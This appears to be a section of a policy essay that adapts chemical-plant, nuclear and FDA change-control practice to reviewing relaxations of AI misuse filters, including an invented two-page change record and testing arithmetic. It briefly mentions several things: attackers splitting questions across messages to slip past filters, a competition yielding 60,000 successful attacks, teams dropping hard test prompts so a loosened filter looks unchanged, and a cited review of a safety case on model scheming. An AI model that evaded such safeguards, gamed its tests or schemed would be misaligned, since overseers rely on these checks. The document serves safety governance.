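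Suppose a policy team raises the score at which a filter blocks questions. Rismani and colleagues count a badly chosen filter threshold as an unsafe control action, because it can let too much harmful material through or block too much legitimate use. Analysts would ask how a competent team could choose badly. The team might be relying on the account monitor to catch whatever gets past the filter, when the people who run the monitor made it less sensitive last month without telling anyone. Missing feedback between teams was common in all three case studies. The researchers also added a type of scenario that STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards, so a filter can need a review even if nobody has changed it.

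These case studies show that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that it finds more hazards than a good workshop would. One researcher did most of the analysis.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP for AI developers, while *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends it, among other methods, for AI models. The disagreement may be partly about scale. HAZOP looks unworkable for a whole company, but a single filter has a defined purpose and settings, so a team could sensibly ask what would happen with "no" filtering on some route or "less" filtering in some language. The first question might have uncovered the contractor chats that ran without Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

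When reviewers can't estimate an effect, they can leave a safety margin. The European code of practice calls for a margin that accounts for weak tests and for safeguards that people get around, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often omit it.

### Attackers look for the gap

Unlike a chemical hazard such as propane, people who want to misuse a model search for weak safeguards and tell each other what works. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a month to get past a filter that misses 5% of them, so 50 succeed. If the developer loosens the filter until it misses 10%, a reviewer who assumes the same number of attempts would expect 100 successes. But if word gets around and attempts rise to 3,000 a month, 300 will succeed, and probably more as people copy the methods that worked.

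*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that one public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The review also notes that people hired to attack a model before release regularly fail to find its weaknesses. A low miss rate on the day of approval is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low over the following month.

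Computer security is a better guide here than process safety because its analysts routinely take the attacker's point of view. A developer could ask skilled people to attack the safeguards with the proposed change in place, then let the approval expire after a few weeks unless somebody repeats the attacks. The time period can look like a formality on a plant's form, but here it would become one of the most important entries. The record would also be sensitive, since a full account of what the filter now lets through would help attackers. The public might get a summary while an auditor or regulator reads the rest.

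### Too many changes to review

A plant might approve hundreds of changes in the five years between hazard analyses. A large AI developer could easily make that many changes to its software in a day. Developers' own models now write much of their code, so the number of changes can grow much faster than the number of people able to check them. Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026 in response to a similar problem. A model could also review the changes, but if the same model wrote the code, it may well overlook its own mistakes.

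Most of these changes don't affect safeguards, though, and MOC would only need to cover the ones that do. Software also makes part of MOC easier, because common programming tools record every edit and can block changes to a chosen file until a second person approves them. If a filter's settings are in such a file, nobody has to remember that loosening it requires a review. A developer can therefore make it much harder to skip the review than it was at Kuraray, where operators could disable an interlock without filling out a form.

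This would not have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI weakened its main reward signal by adding others. To catch a change like that, a developer has to measure each safeguard regularly and start a review whenever its performance drops, whatever the cause. Dobbe explains that Leveson similarly wants people to watch for unsafe changes during operation, because systems tend to drift towards higher risk. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences are especially likely to decay under pressure to cut costs, and that the drift is predictable enough to manage.

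The pace of change also affects what regulators and standards bodies can usefully specify. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. They note that ISO, the main international standards body, reviews its standards every five years. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. A standard that fixed a filter's threshold would soon be out of date, but one that fixed the procedure for changing the threshold might last. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that developers set clear criteria for when to update their risk management, which would make it easier to spot an update made at a suspiciously convenient time.

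### Changes nobody can undo

An electrician can remove a bypass in a few minutes, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because anyone can copy them.

Plants face irreversible harm too, and MOC exists largely to prevent it. Disabling an AI safeguard can allow permanent damage even if the safeguard is easy to restore. If a developer disables a filter for 72 hours and someone obtains working instructions for a weapon, restoring the filter won't take the instructions away. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks whose effects could be immediate or irreversible. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer could reverse the consequences of a change as well as the change itself.

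MOC can still govern a release of weights, but all the work has to be done before the release. Reviewers should assume that users will remove every safeguard they can, so they can't rely on filters that run on the developer's servers. That assumption also casts doubt on "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove dangerous knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that unlearning usually works until the model is attacked, and that attackers can then easily recover the knowledge. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, at least for complex scientific subjects.

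This matches a long-standing rule in safety engineering that making a product safe by design is better than adding guards, and that guards are better than warnings. The developer can also host the model on its own servers for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights, so that it learns about problems while it can still withdraw the model.

### Can a competitor's conduct be a technical basis?

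Developers sometimes want to relax a safeguard because a rival has weaker ones, but that is no engineering reason to expect the result to be safe. A refinery manager could not justify bypassing an interlock by pointing out that another refinery runs without one.

Dobbe uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Competition pushed Boeing to put new engines on an existing aircraft. The company still needed to find out how the aircraft would fly with them, but it bypassed certain checks on how they would affect the autopilot, and two aircraft crashed.

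A better version of the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's model readily explains how to grow a dangerous virus, blocking the same explanation does less good. This is a factual claim about what the safeguard achieves, so it belongs in the hazard review. Reviewers can test it by putting the same questions to both models, and they should check whether the rival's help is as good and as easy to get. They should also set an end date for the loosening, because the rival may fix its model next week and leave the loosened model as the only source.

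The choice of baseline affects whether a relative test keeps risk from rising. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline keeps moving, industry-wide risk can rise without anyone noticing, which the review compares to boiling a frog. European transport regulators also use a relative test, but they require a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Their test prevents risk from rising because it compares new systems with good practice, whereas a comparison with the least careful competitor allows risk to rise.

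Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that the least careful companies would set the pace if it paused. That argument is more about strategy than about the effect of any one safeguard. A board may reasonably accept more risk for such a reason, but it should then record that it accepted the risk, as the 1989 guidelines on variances advise, and not give the strategy as the technical basis for the change. Competition can explain why a company wants a change and sometimes provide evidence about its effects, but the company still needs an engineering reason.

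### Who checks from outside

Much of what outsiders know about MOC failures comes from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), whose investigators obtained internal records such as the meeting notes from Torrance and the old forms from Geismar. But outside scrutiny of plants has serious limits. OSHA's fines after Geismar were small, and the CSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

At the end of 2026, several bodies watch AI developers, each with a limited role. California and the European Union can penalize developers, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI's internal systems, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's test incidents, but this work depends on the companies' cooperation. None of these bodies appears to have a standing duty to investigate every serious AI accident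 and publish its findings.

An invited investigator can do excellent work, but the company has a lot of influence over what the investigator sees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early AI audits which found that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. Researchers have proposed paying for audits from a common fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish criticism. EPA's rules for independent auditors at chemical plants address the same problem.

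Others have called for AI developers to adopt this kind of scrutiny. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers have a duty of care to document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned inspections and standardized documentation among the tools that could carry over from other industries. Neither proposal is specific to loosening safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, but not with chemical plants.

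An AI accident would in one respect be easier to investigate than the accident at Geismar. The supervisor there had died, so CSB could only infer who had opened the hot-water valves, while Anthropic could search detailed records of what its models had done. But the company holds those records and decides where to look, and its first search was incomplete.

Punishment also affects what people write down. Leveson regards blame as "the enemy of safety", and people often don't report problems because they fear the report may count against them. An employee who writes a doubt in a change record might worry that a prosecutor will quote it later. For chemical plants, the CSB investigates accidents and leaves fines to other agencies, and that separation would be worth copying for AI.

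### Which parts carry over

Dobbe himself warns that it is naive to expect system-safety methods to apply straightforwardly to AI. The simplest parts of MOC transfer best, because people can write down the reason for a change, name an approver and tell the affected staff without understanding how a model works.

| Part of MOC | Does it carry over? | Reason or adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason, named approver, notice to staff | Unchanged | Does not depend on understanding the model |
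| Time limit | Unchanged, but more important | Attackers adapt and competitors change their models |
| Design basis | With adaptation | Specify the safeguard, its users and what the model can control |
| Replacement in kind | With adaptation | Exempt identical copies, but not retrained versions with equal scores |
| Hazard review | With adaptation | Add skilled attackers and a margin for unreliable tests |
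| Trigger for a review | With adaptation | Lock the settings and measure each safeguard regularly |
| Restoration of the original state | No counterpart for published weights | Complete the whole review before release |
| Agreed limits on risk and long accident records | No counterpart yet | Regulators and researchers would need years to develop them |
| Independent accident investigator | No counterpart yet | Governments would have to create one |

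A developer could make all of the adaptations itself. It could even hire a permanent team of investigators, but the team would depend on the company for its access and budget while investigating the company's decisions.

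## What would a change record for an AI safeguard contain?

A change record for loosening one AI safeguard could fit on two pages. Most of its fields can come from the change records that chemical plants use, with a few added for problems that plants handle badly or do not have. An invented example shows how the fields work.

A developer's chatbot receives 50 million requests a day, and about 50 of them are for help making a biological weapon. A filter scores every request and blocks those above a threshold. It catches 98% of the dangerous requests, so about one a day gets through. It also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, about 250,000 a day, many of them from students and nurses.

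The product team wants to raise the threshold. Detection would fall to 96%, so two dangerous requests a day would get through, and false refusals would fall to 0.2%, or about 100,000 a day. The developer would answer about 150,000 more harmless requests and one more dangerous request a day than it does now.

### The completed record

| Field | Origin | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Current safeguard and its original purpose | Process safety | Blocks requests from the public for help with biological weapons. Misses 2% of attacks; the specification allows at most 5% |
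| Proposed relaxation | Process safety | Raise the blocking threshold, so that misses rise to 4%. New instructions for staff who handle complaints about refusals |
| Technical basis | Process safety | Nearly all requests that score between the two thresholds are coursework or clinical questions |
| Hazard review | Process safety | Expected misses rise from one to two a day. Most of the new misses in testing were questions split across several messages |
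| Effect on other safeguards | Addition | The account monitor counts blocked requests, so it will flag fewer accounts |
| Total change from the original baseline | Addition | The filter missed 1% at launch, so misses will be four times the original level |
| Duration | Process safety | 30 days, after which the old threshold returns automatically |
| Compensating measures | Process safety | A slower, more accurate filter rereads every newly allowed request within an hour |
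| Approver | Process safety | The head of safety, who is not responsible for user numbers |
| Dissent | Addition | One engineer wants the slower filter to run before the chatbot answers |
| Conditions for reversal | Addition | Restore the old threshold at once if misses exceed 5% in a new test, the account monitor fails, or the chatbot gains access to laboratory tools |
| Later check | Addition | On day 21, someone outside the team repeats the attacks with new prompts and confirms which threshold is in use |

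The technical basis, hazard review, duration and approver come from OSHA's paragraph (l). Changes to operating procedures, the remaining item on OSHA's list, are part of the proposed relaxation here. The compensating measures come from the 1989 guidelines on variances, and the original purpose comes from the design records that plants must keep. Good plants already do some of what the additions require, but paragraph (l) does not explicitly require any of them.

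The record should have a separate field for effects on other safeguards, such as the account monitor. Suppose the monitor flags any account with three blocked requests in a week. The new threshold would cut the number of blocks by 60%, mostly by allowing requests that should not have been blocked. But someone who works up to a dangerous question through a series of borderline ones might no longer get the three blocks needed to be flagged. The product team may not know how the monitor counts, so the form should require them to ask the people who run it. The problem is easy to fix, because the monitor can keep counting requests that the old threshold would have blocked.

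The compensating measure is practical because the slower filter has to read only the newly allowed requests, about 0.3% of the total. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of those requests, staff would get 1,500 false alarms a day and at most about one real alarm, and they would soon stop checking carefully.

The engineer who dissented has a good point. Rereading a request after the chatbot has answered may lead to a closed account, but it can't take the answer back. Running the slower filter first would add 20 seconds to each of these requests. The product team might object to the delay, but most people who send them would presumably prefer it to the refusal they get now. If the slower filter caught 90% of the dangerous requests it read, misses would rise from one a day to only 1.1. Recording dissent may therefore improve the proposal as well as give the objection a fairer hearing.

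### How much testing the numbers need

The miss rates are the hardest numbers in the record to establish. To compare two versions of a filter, testers try each on a set of harmful prompts and count the misses. They conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula correspond to those two choices, and the number of prompts for each version is:

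(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

In a test of that size, the old version would miss about 23 prompts and the new one about 46. With only 200 prompts per version, the expected misses would be 4 and 8, and the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. A team that ran the smaller test could truthfully report finding no significant difference, even though the new version misses twice as many prompts.

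The formula assumes independent samples, meaning a separate set of prompts for each version, with no prompt related to another. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one ten times, they have far less evidence than 1,000 separate questions would give. A change that only moves the threshold is easier to test, because testers can score one set of prompts once and see which fall between the two thresholds. About 400 prompts would then be enough to detect the difference. This method doesn't work for a retrained filter, because retraining gives every prompt a new score.

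Detecting an increase also takes less evidence than measuring it precisely. If the new version missed 46 of 1,140 prompts, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to just over 5%, and the top of that range is above the specified limit.

The benefit is much easier to measure than the harm. A test that distinguishes a false refusal rate of 0.5% from one of 0.2% needs about 6,100 harmless requests per version, and the developer receives 50 million a day. Only 50 real attacks arrive each day, and the developer can't easily recognize the ones it missed. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen allowed requests would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding a dangerous one. The product team will therefore see the improvement by the next morning but may not see the harm for months.

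### What the numbers can't decide

One more missed request a day is 365 a year. If one in a million led to an attack, the change would add a risk of about 1 in 2,700 a year. If one in 10,000 did, the added risk would be nearly 4% a year, which no sensible board would accept. Testing the filter can't show which figure is more accurate, because that depends on how much the chatbot's answers help an attacker and what else the attacker would need.

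The 50 daily attempts are an estimate too. If the true number were 500, the change would let through ten more a day.

The harm from a wrong refusal varies just as much. A student may lose a minute, while a nurse with an urgent question about an infection could lose something more important. Dividing 150,000 by one gives equal weight to a missed weapons request and a student's lost minute, which makes the trade look overwhelmingly good.

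The test results are still useful because they rule out the claim that the change has no downside, and they show that the proposal depends on a judgment about how harmful a miss is. The approver should record the figure they assumed for that harm, so that a biologist can later tell the company if it was wrong.

### Which changes need approval

Operators of American nuclear plants have decades of experience in deciding which changes they can approve themselves. The rule is 10 CFR 50.59, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It covers changes to the plant as its safety analysis report describes it. Operators can make many of these changes on their own authority, but they need the agreement of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a change meets any of eight criteria:

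- more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers
- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- the possibility of a new type of accident
- the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
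- a breach of, or a change to, a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- a departure from the methods used to show that the plant is safe

Operators must first decide whether they are making a change. The NRC gave the example of a pump's bearings when it explained the current rule in the Federal Register (1999). The safety report may not mention the bearings, but an operator who replaces them with a different kind must check whether the pump will still do its job. Similarly, an AI team that replaces the tool for detecting a message's language may not see this as a change to the weapons filter, but the filter could miss more attacks if it relies on the tool. The NRC also decided that an operator may take equipment out of service for maintenance without this review, but that leaving it out for a long time has the same effect as removing it.

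Replacement in kind could cover restoring an identical copy of an AI filter, or moving the filter to new servers if it still gives the same scores on a fixed set of prompts. A nuclear plant operator must keep a written explanation of why a change did not need the NRC's approval, and send the agency a summary at least every 24 months. A developer could likewise explain why a change did not need approval in a line or two of a log that an auditor can sample.

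The criterion on methods may be the most useful one for AI. The NRC worried that an operator could revise a safety analysis and then make a change to the plant that passed under the revised analysis. Similarly, a developer could drop the hardest prompts from its attack test and then loosen the filter. The filter would then appear to miss no more attacks than before. Any change to how a developer tests a safeguard should therefore need the same approval as a change to the safeguard.

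### How small is minimal?

The NRC treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the margin left before the legal limit. For some types of accident, the dose must also not exceed a lower guideline value. In one NRC example, the calculated dose to control-room staff is 4 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 5 rem. A change that raises the dose to 4.5 rem needs approval because it uses up half of the remaining margin, even though the dose stays within the limit.

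The same arithmetic works for the filter. It misses 2% of attacks and the limit is 5%, so the margin is 3 percentage points. A team could raise misses to 2.3% after a short review, but a rise to 4% would use two thirds of the margin and need senior approval.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, supported the rule but found the 10% figure insufficiently justified, though some members thought this concern was overdone. One member, Graham Wallis, pointed out that repeated reductions would eventually bring the margin effectively to zero. If each change uses the full 10% of the remaining margin, seven changes use up just over half of the original margin and 22 use up 90%. The NRC compares each proposal with the current plant, so an AI record also needs the field for total change. Wallis added that reducing a margin makes sense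 when people have become more certain about the risk, and the technical basis would be a good place to address whether they have.

It would be dangerous to copy another part of the NRC's guidance, which lets operators disregard an increase that is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in their estimates. AI developers are so uncertain about miss rates that this rule could excuse almost any increase. Distinguishing a 2% miss rate from 2.3% with independent samples would take about 37,000 prompts per version, and a team with 200 prompts could dismiss a doubling of the miss rate as noise.

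The nuclear rule may soon become looser. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let operators use calculations of overall risk to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators could also change some methods of analysis without a review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Reactor operators have established ways of calculating overall risk, but an AI developer that copied the new flexibility would have to supply numbers like the one-in-a-million guess about missed requests.

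### Who should approve

A developer could let a colleague outside the team approve a change if it uses less than a tenth of the remaining margin, affects no other safeguard and keeps misses below twice their original level. A senior person who isn't responsible for the product should decide on any change that doesn't meet these conditions, on removing a whole safeguard, and on any change to the tests.

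Outside approval makes sense where a mistake could cause mass harm and the change either exceeds the specified limit or can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. The filter change is a borderline case because the filter's true miss rate may be slightly above 5%. A cautious head of safety would either test more prompts or send the record to an outside reviewer. But no regulator has the job of approving such changes for AI, so the developer would have to choose the reviewer itself.

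The rules should also prevent teams from bundling changes in one record. The NRC was concerned that an operator might evaluate several changes together and let an improvement hide a loss. A developer that improves its account monitor and loosens its filter in the same release should write two records. The developer may have good reasons to accept the combination, but a reader should be able to see what it gave up.

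### Should loosening need more evidence than tightening?

Tightening a safeguard can do harm too. A stricter filter may refuse a nurse's legitimate question or send people to a less careful competitor. It can also interfere with other protections, for example by producing so many alerts that staff miss the real ones. Tightening and loosening therefore both need screening. The nuclear rule likewise counts both additions and removals as changes.

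However, approval to loosen a filter should require different evidence from approval to tighten one. A developer that tightens a filter too much will hear about it from users within days and can reverse the change, but one that loosens it too much may find out only after somebody has used an answer the filter should have blocked. Commercial pressure also tends to favour the looser setting.

Whoever wants to loosen the safeguard should have to show that misses will stay below the limit. Failing to find a difference between the old and new versions should not be enough. If the true miss rate is 4% and the limit is 5%, a test with the usual 80% power would need about 2,700 prompts for the new version alone to show this, while the earlier comparison needed about 1,140 for each version. For an urgent tightening, the team could act at once and complete the record afterwards, but it is hard to think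 of an emergency that would justify loosening a weapons filter before the record is complete.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they will have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

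The tests may be the most valuable part of the record. In slides on a 2024 draft for medical devices generally, the FDA says a plan should be specific and include acceptance criteria set in advance. If a team chooses its pass mark before seeing the results, it can't move the mark afterwards to fit them. The FDA also warned that departures from an authorized plan could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*.

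An AI developer could write a similar plan for its filter. The plan might let the team move the threshold as often as it liked, provided that each new setting missed no more than 2.3% of a fresh set of attacks and other safeguards kept working. This would spare reviewers a lot of routine work. The proposed change to 4% would fall outside the plan and need its own record.

The FDA intends these plans to support gradual improvements to devices, and someone other than the manufacturer approves them. A developer that authorized its own plan for loosening safeguards would have much less reason to make it strict. Attackers also adapt, so the plan should expire after a few months even if nobody has broken it.

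### When an approval goes out of date

A safety case usually describes a system at one moment. People keep a dynamic safety case current by checking its claims against new evidence and revising it when the system changes. A change record is directly relevant to the safety case because loosening a safeguard can make one of its claims false.

Suppose the developer's safety case assumes that fewer than 500 dangerous requests get through each year. An increase from one a day to two would raise the yearly total from 365 to 730. The filter would still be within its 5% limit, but the safety case would no longer hold. For each claim, the safety case should list the safeguards the claim depends on and how well they must work, so that whoever fills out the record can look up which claims the change affects.

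*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), produced for the US Department of Defense, similarly argues that a judgment that an AI system is acceptable has to depend on continuing work to maintain it. People should recheck the system at regular intervals or when something important happens, because retraining or changes in its surroundings can alter its behaviour.

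The clearest list of such events comes from an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found no adequate account of how long the argument would hold or what would overturn it. They thought this especially important because some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so Google DeepMind would be working to add them.

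Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers name the events that require a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a change in who uses the model and for what. They also recommend setting measurable limits and watching for signs that the case has failed. They argue that test results for one version guarantee nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats the tests. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

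These criticisms may be slightly harsh on Google DeepMind. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They had little contact with the company and praised it for publishing the case at all. The recommendation about triggers makes sense whichever purpose the case served, and the conditions for reversal in the filter record apply it to a single safeguard. "If the risk increases" would be a useless trigger because a trigger has to be something people at the company can observe, such as the chatbot gaining access to laboratory tools.

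### Delay, workload, secrecy and legal risk

While reviewers consider the filter, the developer wrongly refuses about 150,000 requests a day that it would otherwise answer, so people will look for ways around a slow review. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An outside review on that scale would be too slow to repeat for every relaxation, so outsiders would have to look at one narrow question or approve a plan in advance.

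The total workload may be manageable. Suppose a developer makes 400 changes a year that might affect a safeguard. If it screens out 300 in ten minutes each, gives 80 a two-hour review and spends 40 hours on each of the other 20, the total is 1,010 hours, about half of one employee's working year. These figures are guesses, and writing thousands of good attack prompts would take much more time. But sorting changes into tiers probably affects the workload more than the length of the form does, since giving all 400 changes the full review would take 16,000 hours.

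Internal auditors could check whether people use the procedure honestly. Gomez and colleagues would have them review release decisions and the power to override controls, and report to the board. They expect audits of the models themselves to be the most expensive and to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Audits of how the company makes decisions are cheaper and last longer. An auditor could therefore sample the change records and leave most of the attack testing to specialists.

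Parts of the completed record, such as the filter's weakness with questions split across several messages, would have to stay secret. Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a developer withholds evidence, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. The public version of the filter's record could include the purpose, the direction of the change, the approver's role and the end date, but not the threshold or the pattern of misses.

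Legal risk is harder to deal with. If someone were seriously harmed, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a record showing that the company had expected one more dangerous answer a day and accepted it. Employees may respond by writing less, or by sending everything through the legal department, where engineers will never read it. But a company with no record would have trouble showing that it had considered the danger at all. Under California's law, if a developer included this procedure in its published framework, skipping a review could count as a violation, so the developer might prefer to keep the procedure as an internal rule that nobody can enforce.

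Barrett and colleagues recommend that the organization, rather than individual employees, be the author of a safety case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. But a change record needs a named approver, since at Torrance five managers signed and none checked. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the approver's name in the internal record and publish only their role. Dissenters should be able to leave their names off both the internal and published versions.

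### Which plant failures the record could catch

| Field | Failure at a plant that it might have caught |
|---|---|
| Current safeguard and its original purpose | Torrance: the variance did not mention the catalyst that had to cover the valve |
| Proposed relaxation | Baltimore: a one-line instruction for a short burst of steam led to a continuous flow |
| Technical basis | Texas City: in 1997 nobody wrote down why the open vent could stay |
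| Hazard review | Flixborough: nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe |
| Effect on other safeguards | Geismar: the new valves cut the reboilers off from their relief valve |
| Total change from the original baseline | Texas City: nobody added up the people in the trailers |
| Duration | Torrance: managers reused a 2012 approval in 2015 |
| Compensating measures | Kuraray: operators continued the start-up without the interlock |
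| Approver | Texas City: people moved into a trailer that the superintendent had not approved |
| Dissent | Torrance: a supervisor dismissed an operator's doubt about the steam flow |
| Conditions for reversal | Torrance: work continued after escaping steam showed that the catalyst plug had gone |
| Later check | Geismar: staff marked a repair complete with one reboiler unprotected |

A change record might help, but each field works only if someone fills it in carefully. The reviewers at Geismar answered a question about car seals in 2001 and got it wrong. A field for effects on other safeguards would have given them another prompt, but they could still have written "none" in good faith.

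A change record helps only if someone starts one, and people may not notice that they are making a change. The crew at Anacortes thought they were finishing a shutdown, and the operators at Texas City had overfilled the tower so often that it no longer seemed like a departure. An AI developer needs regular measurements to catch similar unnoticed changes, such as a filter becoming less effective because users have switched to a language it handles badly.

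Staffing and budget cuts would also not require the form. If the developer halved the team that reads the account monitor's alerts, the monitor would flag the same accounts, but fewer people would review them. The NRC also excludes administrative matters such as job titles and reporting lines from 10 CFR 50.59, and expects other rules to cover many of them. A developer could at least require a record whenever it cuts a team that an existing record lists as a compensating measure.

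A form also cannot make managers act on what they read. BP's reviews called for more operators in the control room during start-ups, but the refinery did not provide them. At NASA, people approved one waiver after another for a joint they knew was damaged. The field for total change might have made those approvals more uncomfortable, but a group that has come to regard the damage as normal can still fill in the field and sign the form.
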